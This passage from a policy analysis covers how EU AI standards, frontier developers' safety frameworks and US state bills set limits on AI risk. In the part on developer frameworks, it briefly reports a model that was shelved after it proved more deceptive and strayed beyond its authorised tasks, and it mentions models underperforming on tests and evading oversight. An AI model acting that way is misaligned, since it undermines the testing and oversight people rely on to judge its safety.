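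The Court of Justice held that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard determines whether a product benefits from the presumption. The judges stressed that the Commission starts and supervises the process. The Commission accepts that the ruling requires it to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text before citing it.

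The ruling also held that the Irish court did not have to apply the presumption when deciding whether the supplier had broken the sales contract. By the same reasoning, a hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic tool could probably still sue the seller for breach of contract, even if the tool met every AI standard and regulators therefore presumed it safe.

The second case was about access to the standards. Standards bodies earn money by selling them, so a company or citizen often has to pay to read the rules. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two organisations. It held that the standards were part of EU law, so there was an overriding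 public interest in letting people read them.

Anyone should therefore be able to obtain a cited AI standard from the Commission, but it is less clear whether they can find out how the committee wrote it. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not convinced that the law was so clear. In a letter published with her office's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

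These papers matter more for AI than for toys. If a standard allowed a certain error rate, people whose disability the software handles badly would want to know whether the committee had considered a lower rate, and who opposed it. They also have few ways to challenge the standard, because only the European Parliament and national governments can formally object to one that has been cited. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw it.

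### The AI standards arrive late

According to Anjinho (2025), the Commission asked for the first AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August.

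ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, explains how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The Commission considered it for the Act's requirement on quality management but rejected it, partly because the Act uses "risk" in a different sense. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the effect on a company's own plans. A recruitment firm might manage the risk of bad publicity well while its software continued to treat applicants unfairly.

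Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Accounts give different adoption dates for the Regulation because the process had several stages. Parliament and ministers approved the text in June, as the trade association Leaseurope reported. The Regulation's official date is 8 July, when it was signed. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it came into force three days later.

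The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as tools for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. Some public IT systems have until the end of 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

According to the Regulation's preamble, compliance was harder than expected because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. Companies had a fair complaint, since they would have had to redesign products without knowing what regulators would accept. But the people the Act protects did not cause the delay. Job applicants, for example, will wait sixteen months longer for its safeguards, partly because a private committee did not finish the standards on time.

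The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission had proposed to start the duties after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on the same dates at the latest. Fixed dates give the standards bodies less influence over when the duties start. The Commission could also reduce their influence over the law's content by writing common specifications under Article 41, but it said in February 2026 that it was not planning to do so. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

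In the same Regulation, the legislature defined one harm itself by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Engineers will still argue about which safeguards are adequate, but no standards committee has to decide whether producing these images is harmful. Elected politicians can evidently write a fairly precise definition when they agree on what to prevent.

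The first AI standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a guide to setting up and running a quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work. It became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

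A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have met only the Act's duty on quality management. The recruitment firm could have excellent procedures for measuring the gap between men and women, recording the result and sending it to the right manager, but the standard does not specify how large a gap is acceptable.

### Testing whether software is "accurate" or "robust"

Under the New Approach, essential requirements should be precise enough for companies and authorities to apply without a standard. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is true of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". They analysed the law, the planned standards and engineers' methods for evaluating models, and found that whether a system meets this requirement depends on four choices: which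 measure to use, how to balance several measures, what data to test on, and what score is enough.

Their main example is an app claimed to be 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 people use such an app and 200 of them have melanoma. An app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99,800 times, making it 99.8% accurate, but it misses every cancer. Most doctors would prefer a second app that finds 180 of the 200 cancers and wrongly alarms 4,990 healthy people, even though it is only 95% accurate.

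The reason is that accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that one missed cancer is as bad as w false alarms. The first app's errors then cost 200w, and the second app's cost 20w + 4,990. The second app is better if

200w > 20w + 4,990, or w > 27.7.

Engineers can calculate the 27.7, but they can't find w in the data because it depends on how people weigh an early death against thousands of anxious weeks and unnecessary biopsies. Anyone who ranks the apps by accuracy has set w at 1, perhaps without noticing.

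The choice of test data can hide another judgement. Suppose 180 of the melanoma patients have lighter skin and 20 have darker skin, and the second app finds the cancer in 168 patients with lighter skin and 12 with darker skin. It detects 90% of cancers overall, but only 60% among patients with darker skin. The Act requires the provider to document accuracy for relevant groups, so an inspector should be able to see the difference, but someone still has to decide whether the app may go on sale.

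The last choice is the pass mark. An app that detects 90% of skin cancers might seem poor compared with a good dermatologist but valuable to a patient who would otherwise wait six months to see one. The British Parliament settled a similar question in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 by choosing careful and competent drivers as the benchmark. The AI Act contains no benchmark for skin cancer apps, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standards will supply one. They expect the planned standard on accuracy to explain how to select and validate a measure, but to leave the value judgements to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

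In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. They compared technical definitions with the Act and with existing and planned standards. They argue that nobody can test robustness without first specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

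One of their examples is software that detects shoplifters. A shop might tolerate false alerts if the system catches most thieves, so it would want the detection rate to stay high when the lighting changes or the shop is crowded. But much of the harm from a false alert falls on the innocent customer whom a guard stops at the door, and that customer might choose a different measure.

The second specification corresponds to Levy and Perl's ε, the range of conditions in which a system must meet its limit. Software that reads hospital scans may receive images taken with different scanners and radiation doses, from patients of different sizes. If the provider chooses the range, it can test on images from one type of scanner and truthfully report that the system is robust. Tamponi and colleagues find that the relevant conditions also depend on the data and the type of model, so one general standard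 is unlikely to list them all.

They propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with separate standards for particular fields, such as medical imaging. A public repository would collect test methods, and providers could add new ones. This scheme fits the problem better than a single standard, though their study does not test it on real systems. It would also take a lot of work. JTC 21 needed more than three years to get its first standard into the Official Journal, and that one applies to every sector. A repository would be quicker to update than a standard, but a neutral reviewer would have to stop providers from adding tests that suited their own products.

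In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system from an art installation. A webcam records the viewer's face, and the plot of a film changes according to the emotion the software infers. They rebuilt the emotion-recognition model and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version failed partly because its data contained too little information on race and age to assess fairness. They then adapted the data, improved the model and assessed it again.

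The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Technical tests also exposed problems that a document review could have missed, which is a good reason for regulators not to rely on paperwork. However, the team was assessing its own work and covered only two of the catalogue's six areas. It ran out of time to cover others that also carried medium risk.

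Autischer and colleagues concluded that the catalogue was useful preparation but could not replace harmonised standards as proof of compliance. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use. Under Article 43, once the high-risk duties applied, a provider could not certify such a system itself without harmonised standards or common specifications. It would need a notified body, whose assessors would lack the same definitions.

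Fairness tests also don't assess whether anyone should use the system at all. A model could recognise emotions equally well in the faces of every ethnic group and still be an intolerable way to monitor staff. EU legislators answered part of that question themselves by banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Who writes the standards

When opening her inquiry in September 2025, Anjinho observed that the standards bodies would have to make discretionary choices and not only technical ones, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). It therefore matters who sits on the committee, but nobody has published a full list. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved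 in JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission, however, cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But in January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provided most participants.

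Neither count is conclusive. People who advertise their committee work online may not be typical, and an "independent" in the questionnaire could be a consultant whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry. The Commission says it has no official statistics and can't see the experts' professional affiliations.

Headcounts may also understate the influence of large companies. Experts join through national standards bodies, so a multinational with offices in several countries can have staff in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that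 already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

Smaller groups do have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management, a trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for their work on standards. The consumer organisation receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the union confederation €366,000, though those sums cover all standards, not only those for AI. Anyone can also comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

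The Commission's main reply is that the work requires people who understand the technology. Campaigners wanted the Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, but those rules would exclude companies that sell AI systems. The Commission's reply is reasonable, because an official who had never built a recruitment tool might write a test that companies could easily cheat or that nobody could run. The toy cylinder is useful partly because people who knew how to test toys helped design it.

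That is a good reason to let practitioners write the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how many cancers an app may miss or how much worse it may perform for people with darker skin. In the case of Mrs Baker, the knitting worker, the British Standard on noise estimated how many people would lose their hearing and left the Government to set the limit. JTC 21 could do the same, but no EU institution has yet set limits for it to refer to.

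The Commission's review does not fill the gap either. Its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting the law. The committee can hardly do both when the law uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". It interprets the Act if it chooses a number, but leaves that choice to the provider if it describes only a procedure. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

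The Commission could set some of the limits itself under Article 41 if the standards dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The work would be slow and contentious. Recruitment, credit, policing and medicine would need different limits, and the Commission would face heavy lobbying over each. But the Commission answers to the European Parliament, and it could publish the objections it received and its reasons for rejecting them.

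Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society. Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly.

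The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, and the Commission says that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are their own affair. But Parliament and national ministers could require committees by law to publish their minutes and disclose their members' employers and clients whenever they write standards that affect people's rights. They could add this requirement to the regulation that the Commission had proposed by October 2026 to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

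## 2023 to 2026: AI developers set their own risk thresholds

The EU's standards committees work on AI systems with a stated use, such as ranking job applicants. Developers themselves wrote the first limits for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024, when governments asked the rest of the industry to do the same.

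### The promises made at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government announced that each company would publish a framework explaining when a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If safeguards could not do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

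The companies kept control over what "intolerable" meant. They agreed to take input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating how likely a disaster would have to be before it stopped.

Governments also promised to set thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU would develop shared risk thresholds and have proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, said companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The governments named two capabilities that could pose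 severe risks: helping terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

The French summit in February 2025 produced no shared threshold, but companies made more progress on their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one and not delivered it.

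### Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, uses the same distinction.

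Take a biological attack that kills at least a thousand people. Here is one limit of each kind:

- **Risk threshold:** releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 1,000.
- **Capability threshold:** the model must not double a novice's chance of success at more than one of the five steps needed to carry out the attack.

The second limit can be worked out from the first. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with the acceptable level of risk, then mapping the ways in which a model could lead to the harm, and then finding the capabilities at which the risk would pass the limit. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously attempt an attack, and that each has a 10% chance of completing each step: having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. (The numbers are invented, and the steps are treated as independent.)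 An attempt then succeeds 0.1⁵ of the time, or 1 in 100,000, and the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. The model's effect is

rise in yearly risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it).

If the model doubles the chance of success at one step, 2 in 100,000 attempts succeed and the yearly risk rises by 1 in 1,000, which is the limit. If the model doubles the chance at two steps, 4 in 100,000 attempts succeed and the yearly risk rises by 3 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit. Evaluators can't observe the yearly risk of an attack, but they can test whether the model helps novices do better at a harmless version of one step.

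The answer also depends on the assumption that 100 people a year make a serious attempt. If only ten did, the model could double the chance of success at each of three steps and stay within the same risk threshold. An AI company has no good way of knowing how many people are trying. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors, while companies know what their models can do. Governments and companies would therefore need to share information to do this calculation well.

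They give several reasons for starting from risk. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company is less likely to restrict a harmless capability or overlook a dangerous one. A company can also compare deaths and economic damage across cyber attacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

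The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose low estimates. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

A capability threshold derived from a bad estimate will still be bad, but the method at least requires the company to write down its assumptions. An intelligence agency that knows an estimate of 100 should be 500 can then correct it. If a company only announces a capability threshold, outsiders have no assumptions to correct. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators, rather than companies, are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds".

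### Marginal risk and rivals' models

The biological example covered only the risk the model added. Companies call this marginal risk, and it is a sensible measure for dangers that existed before AI. But its value depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or the models its rivals already sell.

Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophic cyber attack. Every developer promises that a new model will add no more than 0.1 percentage points, and counts the models already on sale as part of the baseline. Ten models come out, one after another, and each adds exactly the maximum:

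| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added, with rivals' models in the baseline | Added, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2nd | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10th | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

Every release passes, and the risk is now eleven times what it was. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have failed.

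Ziosi and colleagues cite Alaga and Chen's warning about this "boiling frog" effect and find that developers use different baselines. They also describe an older rule in European transport regulation that a new system must not be riskier than the state of the art. None of the ten models would pass that test, because each adds some risk.

Companies can reasonably reply that if a rival's model already gives an attacker all the help he needs, withholding a similar model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. That may be right for a single company deciding about a single release. But it is a poor way for a society to define acceptable risk, because using rivals' models as the baseline lets the least careful developer raise the limit for everyone. Koessler and colleagues add that the problem gets worse if companies include models they expect their rivals to release, since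 each can then justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be. Only someone with authority over all the developers can keep the baseline fixed.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can change a company's limits. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

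Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic argues for this separation on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay in two situations: when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, and when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

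Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds. A model passes one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard itself, but it commits only to protections at least as robust as those it already has.

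Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, which not every company has done. But it decided it could not keep a promise to pause when rivals are racing ahead, which is when such a promise is most valuable.

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks that SaferAI assessed.

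| Developer | Where the limit lies | Who decides | How rivals' models count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and an outside trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Can affect which safeguards are adequate |
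| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Can help justify deployment |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes that a model would "uniquely enable" | A leadership team | A model that adds nothing unique stays below the limit |

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new routes. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified those safeguards.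 This gap became a practical problem on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

Google DeepMind loosened several limits between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that would substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 kept the word "substantially" but dropped the numerical example. The company also merged two cyber thresholds into one, removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and began to allow comparisons with competitors when deciding whether to deploy.

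A draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published the next month, left them out. xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it decided the thresholds were badly chosen or removed them because they were inconvenient.

Even a company that explains its changes can find a threshold hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the current version of the threshold again. Anthropic will not count the threshold as passed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays steady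 because other sources of progress have slowed. The company has a reason for this, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it is revising a threshold that its own model is close to.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

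| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework before Anthropic rewrote it in 2026. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, then ranked that framework third, with a score of 24%.

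The results on acceptable risk are the most relevant to a legislator. No company stated its limit as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gave no acceptable probability. xAI set a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, also without a probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

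Nearly every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input when setting its limits. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and information from industry forums, though neither is much like asking the people who would bear the risk.

A company can behave better or worse than its document's score suggests. SaferAI's criteria reward a company for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. They also can't detect broken promises. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report of its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. The scores therefore show how much an outsider could hold each company to, which a regulator would need to know, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

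Low marks for risk analysis are easier to excuse than low marks for governance. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could already copy internal audits and risk committees from banks, but nobody has a proven method for estimating the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic.

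Ziosi and colleagues identify several other gaps, including that developers usually judge one danger at a time and have no agreed way to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. American rocket regulators faced a simpler version of this problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to limit the risk from each of three launch dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If an AI developer added a fourth or fifth danger to its framework, each with its own limit, it would allow more total risk unless it tightened the other limits.

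The rocket regulators could add up their numbers, but nobody knows how to add a risk of cyber attack to a risk of discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that capability thresholds suit harms to fundamental rights, since testing a model's abilities may not reveal those harms. They also point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that much less is known about how companies decide on this internal use. A framework that applied only to public releases would not cover the period before release.

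### The EU's code of practice

The EU has turned company frameworks into a way of complying with the law. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

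The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, lets each developer decide but sets conditions on how. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it must normally define and justify measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

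The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it must allow for tests that underestimate a model, capabilities that improve after testing and safeguards that users bypass. In the biological example, a developer might have to act when its model doubled a novice's success at one step, without waiting for the second. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such a margin.

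By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also impose fines, up to the same maximum as for breaking the high-risk rules.

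Under Article 55, a developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only following the standard creates a presumption of conformity. This makes sense, because a harmonised standard is a fixed text that the Commission has checked, whereas each signatory to the code sets its own risk tiers, which are the most important part. If the presumption applied to the code, a developer could choose a lenient tier, stay within it and leave the regulator to prove that it had broken the law. Without the presumption, the AI Office can ask the developer to justify its choice of tier.

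Companies still define acceptable risk for themselves under this arrangement, but they do so under supervision. This suits a field in which methods change quickly, and a company can no longer settle the question by publishing a vague document. However, the AI Office has no limit of its own to compare with the company's. Its staff must argue about each developer's risk tiers separately, with the people who know the model best, and the public may see little of the discussion.

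### What a shelved model can prove

Developers have two good arguments for continuing to set their own risk thresholds. They know more about their models than anyone else, including which tests the models can cheat and which safeguards slow the models down. They can also act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU's standards committee took more than three years to get its first AI standard into the Official Journal.

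As with the standards committees, these are better reasons to let developers write the tests than to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that can change its limits in a week can loosen them as well as tighten them. The developer also earns the revenue from an early release, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision. Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case was adequate.

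The best evidence in the developers' favour is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, so its internal standards were evidently more than publicity.

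Outsiders could verify much less. They could see that the model did not appear in October. But the 2025 framework set no High or Critical level for deception, and it listed related problems, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests, only as research areas. Outsiders could not work out from it what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed or whether earlier models had only just passed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they could not tell from the framework whether the model had improved or the standard had changed.

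A regulator entitled to see the test results and the pass mark, and to be told of any change to either, could have answered both questions. The AI Office can now demand such documents in Europe, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But if OpenAI had set a low pass mark, met it and released the model, neither power would have helped much unless someone outside the company also had the authority to call the mark too low.

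## 2024 to 2026: American legislatures write catastrophic harm into statute

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have let courts decide that a developer's safety standard was too low. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted narrower laws. Both define a catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage, and leave developers to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

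### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train, along with some models adapted from them. Its name for the outcome to prevent was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
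- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from acts by a model under limited human oversight that would be serious crimes if a person committed them
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed one. They would also have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a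 later violation.

An earlier draft of the bill used a capability threshold, which, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The change to a reasonable care standard made the bill easier to comply with, because it is very hard to show that a model can't do something, but it also made the bill less precise.

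SB 1047 set no numerical thresholds for "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk", and it left the fourth kind of critical harm open-ended. A company about to spend $100 million on training could not be sure whether a judge would later find its precautions adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require anyone to prevent all harm. That is true, but a court would have had little settled practice among AI developers to compare a company's precautions with.

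Under the bill, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive, so a court could have found the whole industry careless. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would also have approved official guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The first guidance was due by January 2027, so the uncertainty would probably have been worst in the first two years.

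SB 1047 also exposed developers to liability for what other people did with their models, because it covered harm that a model "materially enabled". This was a particular problem for companies that let anyone download and modify their models. But the bill excluded harm based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Linklaters' *A delicate balance* quotes OpenAI's argument that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California".

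Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, and did not criticise the reasonable care test. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.

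Both complaints about size are fair, but they are better reasons for adding a second test than for rejecting the bill. A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

### Why computing power is a useful but crude threshold

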